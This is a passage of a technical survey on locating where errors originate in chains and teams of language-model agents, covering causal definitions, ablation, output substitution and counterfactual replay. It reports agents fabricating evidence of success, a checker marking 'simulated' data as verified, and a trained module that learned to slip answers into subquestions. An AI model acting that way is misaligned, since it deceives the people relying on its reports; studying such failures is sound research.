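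Definitions also differ on missed checks. In the previous section's example of a misreading and a missed check, correcting either the reader or the checker would have prevented the failure. Under the Who&When definition, the origin is the reader's mistake because it came first. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), who labelled 220 failed runs in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, would attribute the failure to the checker. They treat a mistake as recoverable as long as a later agent has the job of catching it, so the decisive step is the one where that agent fails to catch it.

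*SearchAuditor* (2026) does the opposite. Its instructions place the decisive step "where the wrong path was set, not the last chance to fix it", on the grounds that almost every failed run could have been rescued later. An attribution method that identifies the reader as the origin would therefore be scored as correct on one benchmark and wrong on another.

A run may also have no decisive step. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) identifies all the steps whose correction alone would rescue a run and takes the earliest, if there are any. There are none in the example with the wrong price and missed fee, because the refund stays wrong until somebody corrects both.

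### How long a mistake stays hidden

Zhao and colleagues labelled three points in 1,184 failed runs of coding agents: the error that determined the failure, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed each run and decided the final labels. The determining error came at a median of step 7, the point of no recovery at about step 12, and the first visible sign at about step 16, in runs with a median length of 27 steps.

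The median gap within a run was only one step, although these medians suggest that agents have about five steps to recover. There was no gap in 39% of the runs, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

In one run, an agent had to find a code repository and build a website in it. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without an error message. The agent took the lack of output as success, and by step 6 it was set on working in the wrong folder. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the version control program reported that the folder was not a repository. Someone who took the first error message as the origin would place the origin 21 steps too late.

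Zhao and colleagues call a run unrecoverable from the point after which they saw no recovery. Every failed run has such a point, so its existence doesn't show that recovery was impossible. Shen and colleagues tested the chance of recovery by continuing each run many times from the suspected point of no return, and found a low chance of success.

### Two sufficient causes, and one cause that forestalls another

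The usual way to test whether something caused an event is to check whether the event would have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses two well-known kinds of case where the test gives the wrong answer.

In *overdetermination*, each of two causes is enough to produce the outcome. Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a lit match, and either would have burned it down. The forest would still have burned if only one of them had been absent, so neither passes the test. The wrong refund is also overdetermined, because the wrong price and the missed fee would each have made it wrong alone.

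In *pre-emption*, one cause acts before another can. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw therefore fails the but-for test, although most people would call it the cause.

Pre-emption can happen in the refund chain too. Suppose the reader wrongly reports that there is no fee, and the calculator has a defect that makes it drop any fee it receives. The defect has no effect in this run because the calculator receives no fee. But if the reader had reported the fee, the calculator would have dropped it, and the customer would still have received 80 euros.

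Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl describe such situations with variables and equations, for example "the forest burns if there is lightning or a match". Under their earlier definitions, one can test whether something is a cause by imagining that other variables were different. If there had been no match, the fire would have depended on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause. By the same argument, the match is also a cause.

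Halpern's 2015 version is stricter because it lets us hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. The arsonist did drop a match, so the forest still burns if we remove only the lightning. It survives only if both are absent, so the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is part of it. Similarly, the wrong price and the missed fee are a joint cause, and these same two errors form the minimal repair set.

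In the bottle example, we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. The bottle would then have survived if Suzy had not thrown, so her throw is a cause. No similar argument works for Billy's throw. In the refund chain, we hold fixed that the calculator did not drop a fee. A correct message from the reader would then have led to 60 euros, so the cause is the misreading, not the calculator's defect.

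A developer who repairs only that cause will still get the wrong refund, because the calculator will now drop the fee. Pre-emption clearly shows that finding what caused a failure is a different task from finding what must change to prevent the next one.

Whether an error counts as a cause also depends on how one describes the failure. In the example with the wrong price and the missed fee, the chain answered 90 euros. Correcting only the price gives 80 euros and correcting only the fee gives 67.50, both still wrong. So neither error passes the but-for test if the failure is "the refund was wrong", but both pass if it is "the refund was 90 euros". Halpern makes a similar point about the forest fire example, where adding variables for how the fire started or how intense it was can turn part of a cause into a full cause. He writes that he knows of no convincing way to prove one definition right,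 and that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful.

His equations determine the outcome once the background facts are given. Applying them to a model that samples its output would mean treating every random draw as one of those facts, and an investigator can seldom hold the draws fixed while changing something else.

Benchmarks need one answer for each run, so some use a tie-breaking rule. *EmbodiedLab* (2026), which tests agents on laboratory experiments, ignores errors that the agent corrected. If two causes are present, it picks the earlier one that is enough to cause the failure by itself. This gives consistent labels, but correcting the labelled error may not save the run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends the verdict "unresolved" when the evidence fits more than one plausible cause. Overdetermination is different, because complete evidence would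 still show two causes.

### Where errors entered in 95 failed runs

Wang and colleagues defined the origin as the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. This definition, unlike that of the decisive step, doesn't require that correcting the fault would have saved the run. Of their 95 failed runs, 88 came from Who&When and seven from a second public collection.

A separate instance of Claude, a language model, annotated each run. It read the whole record and filled in 38 fields, including where the error entered, how it spread and whether anything in the record contradicted it. For each answer about a step, it had to cite a specific place in the record. Wang and colleagues revised the instructions after a trial on 20 runs revealed 14 points where the categories did not fit. They do not report having people check the annotations, so the results depend heavily on Claude's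 judgment.

| Kind of origin | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 | 42% |
| Fabrication | 25 | 26% |
| Misread or dropped observation | 10 | 11% |
| Faulty coordination or handoff | 8 | 8% |
| Fault in a tool or its interface | 7 | 7% |
| Defective task description | 4 | 4% |
| Fault in an outside system | 1 | 1% |

The shares depend on which systems are in the sample. Teams assembled by the program CaptainAgent supplied 59 of the runs, including about 23 of the 25 that began with a fabrication. Magentic-One, a team of agents that people designed by hand, supplied 29 runs, of which about two began with a fabrication. In a fifth of the CaptainAgent runs, the error entered at the very start, mostly because the manager gave its team a garbled or different task.

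Zhao and colleagues used other categories for their coding agents but also found that missing information was rarely the problem. In 58% of their failed runs, the agent had ignored, forgotten or misinterpreted available information. In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success with false evidence, and 84% of these fabrications began at or after the point where the run could no longer recover. Fabrication can therefore be a consequence of a failure as well as its origin.

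In the Who&When runs, the error entered a median of 18% of the way through, or around step 9 of a 50-step run. The symptom appeared a median of 67% of the run's length later.

Wang and colleagues then compared the model's origins with the decisive steps that people had labelled in the same 88 runs. The two were the same in 40 runs. The model's origin was earlier in 37, by a median of three steps, and later in 11. When it was earlier, an agent had usually written a wrong assumption into a plan or list of facts, and the decisive step only acted on that assumption. One would expect this from the two definitions, and it doesn't mean that either label is wrong.

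The 11 later origins are a real disagreement. Wang and colleagues reviewed them and concluded that, in most cases, people had labelled an error that the agents later repaired, while a different error caused the failure. If so, those labels don't fit the Who&When definition, because correcting an error that the agents repaired anyway would not have prevented the failure.

In 34 runs, the model recorded a second fault that also reached the failure. Of these second faults, 26 were independent faults and eight were faults in the harness. If each fault in a run was enough to cause the failure by itself, the failure was overdetermined and the run has no decisive step. The annotations do not show how often this happened, because nobody re-ran the agents with the faults corrected.

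In 32 of the 68 runs (72%) whose records contained evidence against the error, the evidence was already present when the error entered. Agents mostly didn't use it. In 41 runs, it was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms that depended on them as verified.

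The location of the fault also affects whether a restart would help. The model judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the origin would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. The model also judged that an independent reviewer who read the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the errors, and that clear task rules fixed at the start could have caught 67%.

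### Answers that no agent gave

Wang and colleagues noticed that many of the Magentic-One runs ended the same way. The model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, and the run crashed. The harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

They searched the text of all 184 Who&When runs for this crash, a check that did not depend on the annotating model. The crash occurred in 26 of the 58 hand-built runs (45%) and in none of the other 126. In 25 of the 26, the harness supplied the final answer. Human annotators attributed four of these 25 failures to the orchestrator and 21 to another agent, usually the one that browses the web.

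The 21 labels aren't necessarily wrong. The web-browsing agent may have made a mistake that would have ruined the answer anyway. In that case the crash pre-empted the mistake, as Suzy's rock pre-empted Billy's. But the printed answer came from the harness, and the dataset's labels cover only agents. Attribution methods tested on these runs can therefore score well by naming an agent as the origin of an answer it did not give.

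### Failure modes and origins

One can also classify what went wrong instead of naming a step. The best-known classification for teams of agents is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Six experts read 150 records and derived the categories from what they saw. After several rounds of revision, three annotators agreed closely on the labels. A language model then labelled a collection of 1,642 runs.

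MAST has 14 *failure modes* in three categories. The percentages are shares of all the labels given. They differ slightly from those quoted in the previous section, which come from an earlier version.

| Category | Share | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Disobeying the task; disobeying a role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent; acting against one's own reasoning |
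| Checking the work | 24% | Stopping too early; checking too little; checking incorrectly |

Labels like these are useful for comparing systems and choosing what to improve. Cemri and colleagues added a check of the overall goal to ChatDev, a simulated software company of agents, and task success rose by 15.6%. The list does not suit every system. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations require a shared process, and their taxonomy for agents with private information has no equivalents for these modes.

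A failure mode describes behaviour, which may have many origins. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that when information is missing, an agent may have withheld it, ignored it or lost it from the conversation history.

Wang and colleagues measured the overlap by having their annotator assign MAST modes to the same 95 runs. Each of the ten modes that appeared in at least five runs covered between 4 and 11 different combinations of when the error entered and which part of the system it affected first. Of the 44 runs with incorrect checking, for example, 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, six with a corrupted handoff, four with a misread observation and two with a defective task description. A better checker would need different information in each case, such as the source of a claimed fact or the user's original request.

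The count somewhat understates how much a mode reveals about the origin. The annotator gave each run 2.9 modes on average, so one origin usually counts towards about three modes, even if only one of them describes its direct effect. Modes with more runs also have more chances to show different origins. Even so, the 22 runs that stopped too early had 11 different combinations, so a developer would learn little from that label alone about where to look.

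## Replacing or removing a stage

*Ablation* measures how much a stage matters by removing, replacing or altering it, running the chain again and comparing the results. Most ablation studies do this on many tasks and report an average. The average shows where an improvement would help, but it usually doesn't show why a particular run failed.

### What each kind of change measures

Suppose the shop's policy reader misreads the policy on 10% of orders, and the calculator makes a mistake of its own on 20%, independently of the reader. If mistakes never cancel out, the chain is right 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8). A developer can make four kinds of change:

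| Change | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Put a correct output in place of the stage's own | What the chain would gain if the stage never erred |
| Run the stage on a stronger or weaker model | What the chain would gain or lose from that particular swap |
| Delete the stage | What the stage adds beyond whatever takes over its work |
| Alter the stage's input | How much the stage's output depends on the altered part |

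The gain from a correct output is

P(success | correct output in place of the stage's own) − P(success | chain unchanged)

With a correct message from the reader on every order, the chain would be right 80% of the time, a gain of 8 points.

The developer could correct the calculator's output in two ways. Inserting the refund that the customer should get makes the chain right every time, but that would be true of the last stage in any chain. If the developer instead corrects only the calculator's own mistakes and leaves the reader's in place, the chain is right 90% of the time. This 18-point gain is the useful figure because it measures the errors the calculator makes with the input it receives.

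Improving the calculator would therefore help more than improving the reader. The calculator alone causes 18 of the 28 wrong refunds in every 100 orders, the reader alone causes 8, and both err on the other 2. But a developer who blamed the calculator for every wrong refund would be mistaken more than a quarter of the time.

### Correcting an image-captioning system by hand

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) is an early and unusually complete study of this kind. It examined the captioning system that described a blender on top of a cake. The system chains a visual detector, a language model and a ranker. The detector and the ranker receive the picture, but the language model receives only the detector's list of words.

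Nobody had a better version of any component, so Nushi and colleagues paid online workers to play the part of one. For 1,000 images, the workers made the following corrections:

- They added missing objects and activities to the detector's list and removed false ones.
- They struck out captions from the language model that made no sense or were not fluent. They did this without seeing the picture, since the language model doesn't see it either.
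- They chose the best caption from the ranker's top ten.

The researchers put each corrected output back into the system, ran the remaining components, and had workers rate the final caption from 1 to 5. They counted a caption as satisfactory if most raters gave it a 4 or 5.

| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 points |
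| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 points |
| Ranker | 73.6% | 15.8 points |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 points |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the ranker. The whole exercise cost $1,850, which is little compared with the cost of months of engineering on the wrong component. Correcting the language model's captions accounted for $900 of that and produced the smallest gain.

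Removing only the false words from the detector's list raised the share of satisfactory captions to 66.8%, while adding only the missing words raised it to 58.5%, so the detector's main weakness was reporting things that weren't there. Correcting the activities alone lowered the share slightly, to 57.1%, partly because the language model could not always use a correct activity sensibly and produced phrases such as "A woman holding an office".

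A better ranker alone could not have fixed every caption, because for 19.2% of the images, most workers found no suitable caption among the ten available. With all three corrections, 86.9% of captions were satisfactory, which is probably more than a perfect ranker could have achieved with the old captions. The earlier corrections must have given the ranker better captions to choose from.

### How an average hides entanglement

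The three single gains add up to 27.5 points, and the joint gain is 29.1. The 1.6-point difference is the counterpart of the interaction term for two corrections. It is small enough to suggest that the components hardly affect one another, and it may be zero, since each percentage comes from 1,000 images and has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

But opposite cases cancel out in this sum. An image that needs two corrections adds one to the surplus, and an image that either of two corrections would fix subtracts one. If 100 images needed two corrections and either of two would fix another 84, the surplus would be 16 images in 1,000, or 1.6 points, even though the components affected each other's results in 184 images.

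Nushi and colleagues call components *entangled* when their influence on each other makes it impossible to separate their errors. In one of their examples, correcting the detector's word list made the caption worse. The picture showed a teddy bear wearing glasses, with a keyboard. The detector's list also included "computer", and the system's caption was "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". The researchers removed "computer" from the list and raised the score of every remaining word to 1.0. The new caption described a person in glasses holding a teddy bear. The language model assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses, so when "glasses" carried more weight, it produced a caption in which a person wore them.

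Correcting the detector helped a great deal on average across 1,000 images, but it did harm in this picture. Both results are sound, because an average improvement doesn't mean that every image improves.

Kästner and colleagues point out that in conventional software, correcting a component should never make the system less correct, except by exposing another existing bug. Learned components are different because they can learn to compensate for common errors in their inputs. For example, if the language model often mentions people who aren't there, the ranker might learn to avoid captions that mention people. If somebody then fixed this error in the language model, the ranker would still reject captions that were now correct.

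### Correct outputs in a chain of language models

*Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) applied the same kind of substitution to an online shop's customer service chain. A rewriter clarifies the customer's request, a planner works out what the customer wants, a router picks the tool to call, and a responder writes the reply. In the main experiment, all four stages used GPT-4o mini, a small model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, supplied the outputs that counted as correct.

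On 500 tasks, Yoon and Kim replaced the output of one stage at a time and ran the later stages again. A third model scored how far each stage's output was from the correct one, from 0 to just under 1. The "failure index" of a run adds up these scores on a logarithmic scale:

F = −Σ log(1 − score of stage)

A higher index is worse. On a separate set of tasks, the index averaged 1.87 when the chain chose the right tool for its first action and 4.69 when it didn't.

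| Stage with a correct output | Average fall in the failure index |
|---|---|
| Rewriter | 0.357 |
| Planner | 0.817 |
| Router | 1.018 |
| Responder | 0.589 |

The router also ranked first when the chain ran on Llama 4 Scout or Qwen3-32B. The size of these effects is harder to interpret because the index includes the replaced stage's own score, so it falls even if the later stages do no better. The responder has no later stages, so its entire 0.589 effect comes from removing its own score.

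Yoon and Kim then tried a repair that a developer could use in practice. They added five past mistakes, each with its correction, to the prompt of one stage and tested the chain on 111 new tasks. The table shows the change in the failure index, where a negative number is an improvement.

| Model | Examples added to the router | Examples added to the rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +0.243 | −0.191 |
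| Qwen3-32B | +0.683 | −0.659 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.013 | −0.402 |

For GPT-4o mini and Qwen, the repair made results worse at the stage where inserting a correct output had helped most. The gains from repairing the rewriter were not statistically significant by themselves, but for these two models the difference between the two repairs was significant. Rewriting the router's instructions or giving it a stronger model had almost no effect, but inserting the correct router output on the same new tasks lowered the index for GPT-4o mini by 2.007. The substitution had estimated the value of a perfect router, which none of the available repairs came close to producing.

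Yoon and Kim favour the explanation that later stages had adapted to the router's usual errors. Their evidence is thin. They measure adaptation by whether the router's output leads to better results when the router receives better inputs, but that should be true of any stage that works. The five examples, all serious mistakes in choosing a tool, may simply have made the router choose worse.

Substitution can also locate a weakness within a single model call. *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?* (2026) divides answering a technical question into recalling the relevant facts, reasoning from them to a conclusion, and composing the answer. One test adds the correct facts to the prompt, and another adds the correct conclusions. The gain from adding the facts shows how much poor recall lowers performance, the further gain from adding the conclusions shows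 how much poor reasoning lowers it, and any remaining shortfall comes from composing the answer.

### Swapping models and deleting agents

Which agent appears to matter most can depend on how the agents are changed. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of deleting agents, moving them to the older open model GPT-OSS-120B, and giving them improved prompts, in teams running GPT-5.4. On planning tasks from the game Minecraft, in teams with an orchestrator, deletion made a few agents look far more important than the rest, while changing the model spread importance much more evenly. Deleting the orchestrator may leave a team unable to run at all, whereas changing its model leaves an orchestrator in place.

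A developer should therefore test the kind of change they intend to make. When Lu and colleagues used deletion to decide which single agent should get a better prompt, the teams succeeded on 44.2% of tasks on average. The teams succeeded on 48.0% when the researchers chose the agent by measuring the effect of the better prompts directly.

One cannot always predict whether a swap will help or hurt, either. On a set of office tasks, switching the one to three highest-ranked agents to the older model raised success by 1.5 to 6.5 points. The effect also depends on the measure. In a team of medical agents, changing the specialist's model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the ethical reasoning score by 6 points.

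Swapping models seems to give some information about how well a stage does its work. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) estimated how much different models contributed to the planning, reasoning and action parts of an agent. On algebra problems, these estimates correlated with another model's ratings of the same parts at 0.81 for planning, 0.77 for reasoning and 0.67 for action.

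The effect of removing a stage depends on what, if anything, takes over its work. *PublicAgent* (2025) describes a system that answers questions about public data, in which the orchestrator does the work of any missing agent. Judges preferred the full system's reports to those produced without the analysis agent in 76% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model. These figures measure the advantage of a specialised analysis agent over an orchestrator that does the analysis itself. The difference would presumably have been larger if the system had skipped the analysis altogether.

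Removing a stage can also change the task. *TeamBench* (2026) tests teams in which a planner, an executor and a verifier have separate permissions. On 155 tasks with Gemini-3 Flash, removing the verifier raised the average partial score by 5.5 points. Verifiers were not strict enough to help much, since in a larger pool of runs they approved 49.4% of the work that the automatic grader rejected. But when Heng reanalysed published runs from the same benchmark, covering six models and 28 tasks, removing the verifier lowered the pass rate by 11 to 12 points.

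The two results use different tasks, models and measures, so they don't contradict each other. A grading rule may explain part of the difference between them. The default grader requires the verifier's sign-off, and Heng found that single agents often didn't write one. Under this rule, full teams passed 35.4% of tasks and single agents with all the information passed 15.9%. When a missing sign-off didn't count as a failure, the pass rates were 36.0% and 31.1%, and the gap was not significant. A team without a verifier may also lose points for a missing sign-off, regardless of how useful the verifier's checks were.

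### Altering the input and checking for consistency

The methods so far need either a correct output or a way to mark the final answer. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) presents a method that needs neither. It runs a chain on an input and on an altered version of it, then checks whether each stage's two outputs are related as expected. Software testers call the expected relation a *metamorphic relation*.

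In the refund chain, for example, a developer could raise the fee in the policy from 25% to 50%. The reader should then report a higher fee, and the calculator should return less money whenever the reported fee rises. In the misread policy case, the reader reports "no fee" both times, which breaks its relation. The calculator receives the same message twice and correctly returns the same amount. The developer can therefore trace the error to the reader without knowing the correct refund.

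Chowdhury and D'Souza tested *SETA* on a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles, a chain of neural networks that are not language models. A detector finds objects in a picture and, for some, calls a classifier to read details such as the limit on a speed sign. The researchers added fog, snow, blur and other disturbances to the pictures. The detector had to report no new objects, keep the same labels, and place each box with more than 90% overlap with the original. A classifier had to give the same label as before.

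Each stage's score is based on how often the stage broke its relations in tests where the system failed. With fog, the detector scored 0.45, the speed sign classifier 0.30 and the main signal classifier 0.10. The detector scored highest for all ten disturbances in the published results.

These scores are weaker evidence of a cause than they look. A test counts as a system failure whenever any stage breaks a relation, even if the final output is unharmed. If the detector misses a speed sign in the fog, the classifier never runs, and the method counts this against the classifier too, even though the error came from the detector. The scores are also supposed to be shares that add up to 1, but they add up to 0.85 for fog and 1.05 for brightness, so reading them as a ranking is safer. Chowdhury and D'Souza themselves describe the attribution as correlational, not causal.

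A stage can also be consistent without being correct. A calculator that always deducts just half the fee would return less money when the fee rises, as it should, but the amount would be wrong for every order with a fee.

Another useful test is to add information to a stage's input. Bu and colleagues showed the original maths problem again to one stage of a pipeline. In all seven models they tested, including gemma-3-12B, this worked better after the handoff that loses information than before it. Showing only half of the problem text recovered almost nothing, so a developer who restored only part of a missing input could wrongly conclude that the input didn't matter.

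### Corrections that the next stage is not used to

A correct output may look unlike anything the next stage normally receives. In the teddy bear example, the detector's own scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.92, but the corrected list gave every word a score of 1.0, so the language model was responding to the unusual scores as well as to the corrections. Mixing language models can cause similar problems. *AI Agents for Photonic Integrated Circuit Design Automation* (Sharma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain that designs optical chips, in which GPT-4o enforced the format of structured outputs from other companies' models. The paper reports that this mixture sometimes caused errors.

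A developer can reduce this problem by changing only the wrong fact and keeping the stage's usual wording and layout. The developer can also reword some outputs that were already correct. If the chain then succeeds less often, the wording is affecting the results, and it may also explain some of the effect of the real corrections.

Stages trained together are harder to test because they may no longer do the jobs their names suggest. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, trained a chain in which one model splits a question into smaller questions for a solver. The splitting model learned to include the answer in the smaller questions. When the researchers restricted it to splitting questions, 86% of the accuracy gained in training disappeared. Replacing its output with proper smaller questions would therefore lower the chain's accuracy, even though the stage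 was meant to produce such questions.

In another chain, the reader model was supposed to answer from retrieved passages but relied on what it had learned in training. Correcting the passages would barely improve its answers, and a developer could mistake that for evidence that the retriever was already good.

### The cost of combinations and of correct answers

Corrections can depend on each other, so the only complete test is to try every combination, which takes 2ⁿ versions of a system with n stages. Liu tested all 32 combinations of five agent parts, but Baidu's self-driving system Apollo, mentioned by Kästner and colleagues, contains 18 learned models and would need 262,144 versions. The results also may not carry over to another model. In Liu's tests, adding self-reflection to an agent with tools lowered its score by 0.072 with Llama 3.1 8B and raised it by 0.072 with the 70B version.

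Testing one change at a time is often good enough for ranking agents and takes much less computation than Shapley values. Lu and colleagues found that its rankings had average correlations with Shapley rankings of between 0.66 and 0.82, and that it used between a half and a twelfth of the tokens. It did badly on the office tasks, where the correlation was only 0.10 to 0.50. Two of the agents there had the same role, so removing either one would have little effect.

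The order of the corrections matters too. In the captioning study, correcting the detector and the language model added 11.7 points when the researchers measured each alone, but 13.3 points once the ranker was correct. The corrections also depend on the order, because after a change to the detector's list, the language model writes new captions and the workers have to choose the best one again. So a developer can't collect one correct output per stage and reuse it in every combination.

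Substitution, like the search for minimal repair sets, needs known correct outputs. Nushi and colleagues could settle disagreements about captions by majority vote. Yoon and Kim limited their substitutions to the first action in each conversation, the only place where they could define a correct output for every stage. Later in a conversation, the right next step depends on what the chain has already done, including its mistakes.

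## Replaying a failed run with one change

Ablation estimates how much a stage matters across many tasks. To learn what went wrong in one run, a developer can return to a point in that run, change one thing and let the system continue from there. This is called *counterfactual replay*. It tests whether the run would have succeeded if one step had been different, which the record alone can't show.

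### The procedure

1. Record the run, including every model reply and every tool result, in order.
2. Restore the state just before the suspected step.
3. Change one thing, such as the agent's action, a tool result or a message from another agent.
4. Let the same system continue to the end several times, and count the successes.
5. Run a *placebo replay*. Restore the same state, keep the original action, and let the system continue the same number of times.

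With k continuations on each side, the estimated effect is

successes after the change / k − successes in the placebo / k

The placebo is necessary because an agent may succeed on a second try without any help. *Repairs for Whom?* (Liao and Liang, 2026) describes a published rule that accepts a repair if two of three replays succeed. Even if the repair does nothing, an agent that succeeds on half its tries will pass that test half the time.

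To restore a state, a developer can save a copy of the whole system at each step and load it later, or start afresh and execute all the earlier actions again. A third way is to restart the software but answer its model and tool calls from the record. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SymTrace, a system that does this for teams of agents. SymTrace compares each call with the recorded one by position and content, returns the recorded result if they match, and stops if they differ. At the chosen step, it applies the change and reconnects the agents to live models and tools.

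### One email, replayed

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) simulated the back office of an online shop. In one task, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It issued the refunds, emailed the customer at step 43 and declared the task complete at step 44. The automatic check failed the run for a missing or incomplete email.

Thirteen models read the record, and each proposed one replacement action. Two of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-6 Luna, proposed a different email at step 43. The agent then succeeded in 4 of 5 continuations, compared with 1 of 5 when it kept its original email.

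Ten continuations is a small sample. If five of them were going to succeed whichever email was used, the new email would still get at least four of those successes about 10% of the time. A 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from roughly 0 to 83 percentage points. With 20 continuations for each email and the same success rates, it would run from about 29 to 77. In this case there is more evidence, because seven other models also proposed new emails at step 43, and the agent succeeded in all five continuations with each of them.

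Other models chose other steps:

| Change | Successes after the change | Successes in the placebo | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 points |
| Step 34: look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 points |
| Step 42: refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 points |

The placebos differ because each keeps a different part of the original run. The placebo at step 42 keeps the last refund but lets the agent write the email again, which it got right three times out of five without help. The placebo at step 43 keeps the bad email, which the agent corrected only once. A developer who compared the new email with the placebo from step 42 would estimate an effect of 20 points instead of 60, so the placebo has to start at the same step as the change.

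### Redrawing a decision

*Causal Agent Replay* defines five changes that a developer can make at a step:

- draw the agent's action again from the same model
- force a particular action
- replace a tool's result
- edit the history that the agent sees
- let a different model take over from that step

Resampling the action at one step, without correcting it, measures how much the outcome still depended on the agent's choices from that step on. The result is easy to misread because once one step changes, the agent also has to make all the later choices again.

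Suppose an agent looks up an order, decides whether to give a refund and writes a confirmation. It makes the wrong decision half the time, and the other two steps never affect the outcome. After a failed run, a developer would find the following success rates:

| First step drawn again | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Lookup | 50% |
| Decision | 50% |
| Confirmation | 0% |

The lookup seems to matter as much as the decision only because the agent decides again after it. *Causal Agent Replay* therefore selects the latest step at which a redraw has a clear effect (one whose confidence interval excludes zero), in this case the decision.

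Shen and colleagues subtracted each success rate from the one before it. Doing the same here also identifies the decision, because the success rate didn't change at the lookup and the whole 50-point drop came at the decision.

The two calculations give different information. In the ten-step refund run from the section on origins, the rule would select the payment at step 7, since the agent still had a 35% chance of success just before it. Subtraction would also show the 30 points lost at step 2, when the agent assumed that no fee applied. The step the rule selects also depends on the number of replays, because a small effect at a late step may become clear only after many of them.

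*Causal Agent Replay* validates its methods only on artificial models with known causes. In one three-step model, the rule correctly selected the middle step. In another model, the run failed only if two steps both went wrong, and Shapley values divided the responsibility almost equally between them. These tests check the arithmetic under ideal conditions, but they don't show how well the methods work on real agents, whose state is harder to restore and whose success is harder to judge.

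### A repair or a lucky rerun

The simplest way to fix a failed run is to run the whole task again. Luan and colleagues tested how often this works, and whether it repairs the original failure or just avoids it by chance. They ran three multi-agent systems on 200 web tasks and recorded 536 failures. All the agents used DeepSeek V4 Flash at temperature zero.

They first tried to reproduce the failures without fixing anything. Running the whole task again reproduced the failure in 67.97% of attempts. When they instead restored the run up to the step that people had labelled as the failure and continued live from there, the rate rose to 80.78%. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, and a human audit suggested that roughly 3% to 7% of its verdicts were wrong.

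The improvement was modest partly because there was often little to restore. In 71% of the cases, only two or three recorded events came before the labelled step. Replay raised the reproduction rate by 10 points in those cases, compared with 26 points in cases with nine or more earlier events. The live part of a replay can also go differently for reasons unrelated to the agents. In one case, a request to Wikipedia succeeded in the original run but failed in the replay with a "too many requests" error.

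Luan and colleagues then compared several kinds of repair:

| Repair | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Run the whole task again | 3 | 6.90% |
| Run it again after the system reflects on its failed answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Run it again with advice from a critic | 3 | 3.73% |
| Intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Intervene at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Intervene at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.15% |

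SymTrace used fixed rules and a language model to detect symptoms such as repeated actions or a violated constraint. It then restored the run to the suspicious step and gave the agent an instruction suited to the symptom. One such intervention repaired almost three times as many failures as three complete reruns did.

Some of the reruns succeeded by luck. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, and the web pages that the agents retrieved didn't contain the data. One rerun still lacked the data but gave the correct answer, 30%, with a note that it was based on general historical patterns.

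Luck also worked in the other direction. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed.

The 20.15% is also hard to interpret because the method both chose the step and gave the agent guidance. Luan and colleagues point out that their experiment can't separate the two effects. They didn't restart the runs at the same suspicious steps without guidance, which would have been the placebo. The low success rate at random steps suggests that luck accounts for few of the 108 repairs, but we can't tell which ones.

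### Testing diagnoses by their effects

Canale and Soulis used placebo replays to score how well models diagnose failures. Each of 13 models received the complete record of a failed run and had to name one step and one replacement action for it. The researchers removed or shortened free text in the replacement so that a model could not use it to pass instructions to the agent. Each model's score was the average effect of its replacements over 62 failures, with five continuations on each side.

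Grok 4.7 had the highest score, 51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, 32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so the scores don't establish a ranking. Claude Haiku 5.5's score rose to 47.4 when it could reason for longer, and the other Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting. Five of the failures were never repaired by any model, and Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes.

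The placebo runs, which kept the agent's original action at the chosen step, are further evidence that the models were finding harmful actions. When the researchers picked the step at random, 27.7% of continuations succeeded, compared with only 4.5% at the steps Grok chose. A random step often comes before the mistake, so the agent has a chance to avoid it the second time.

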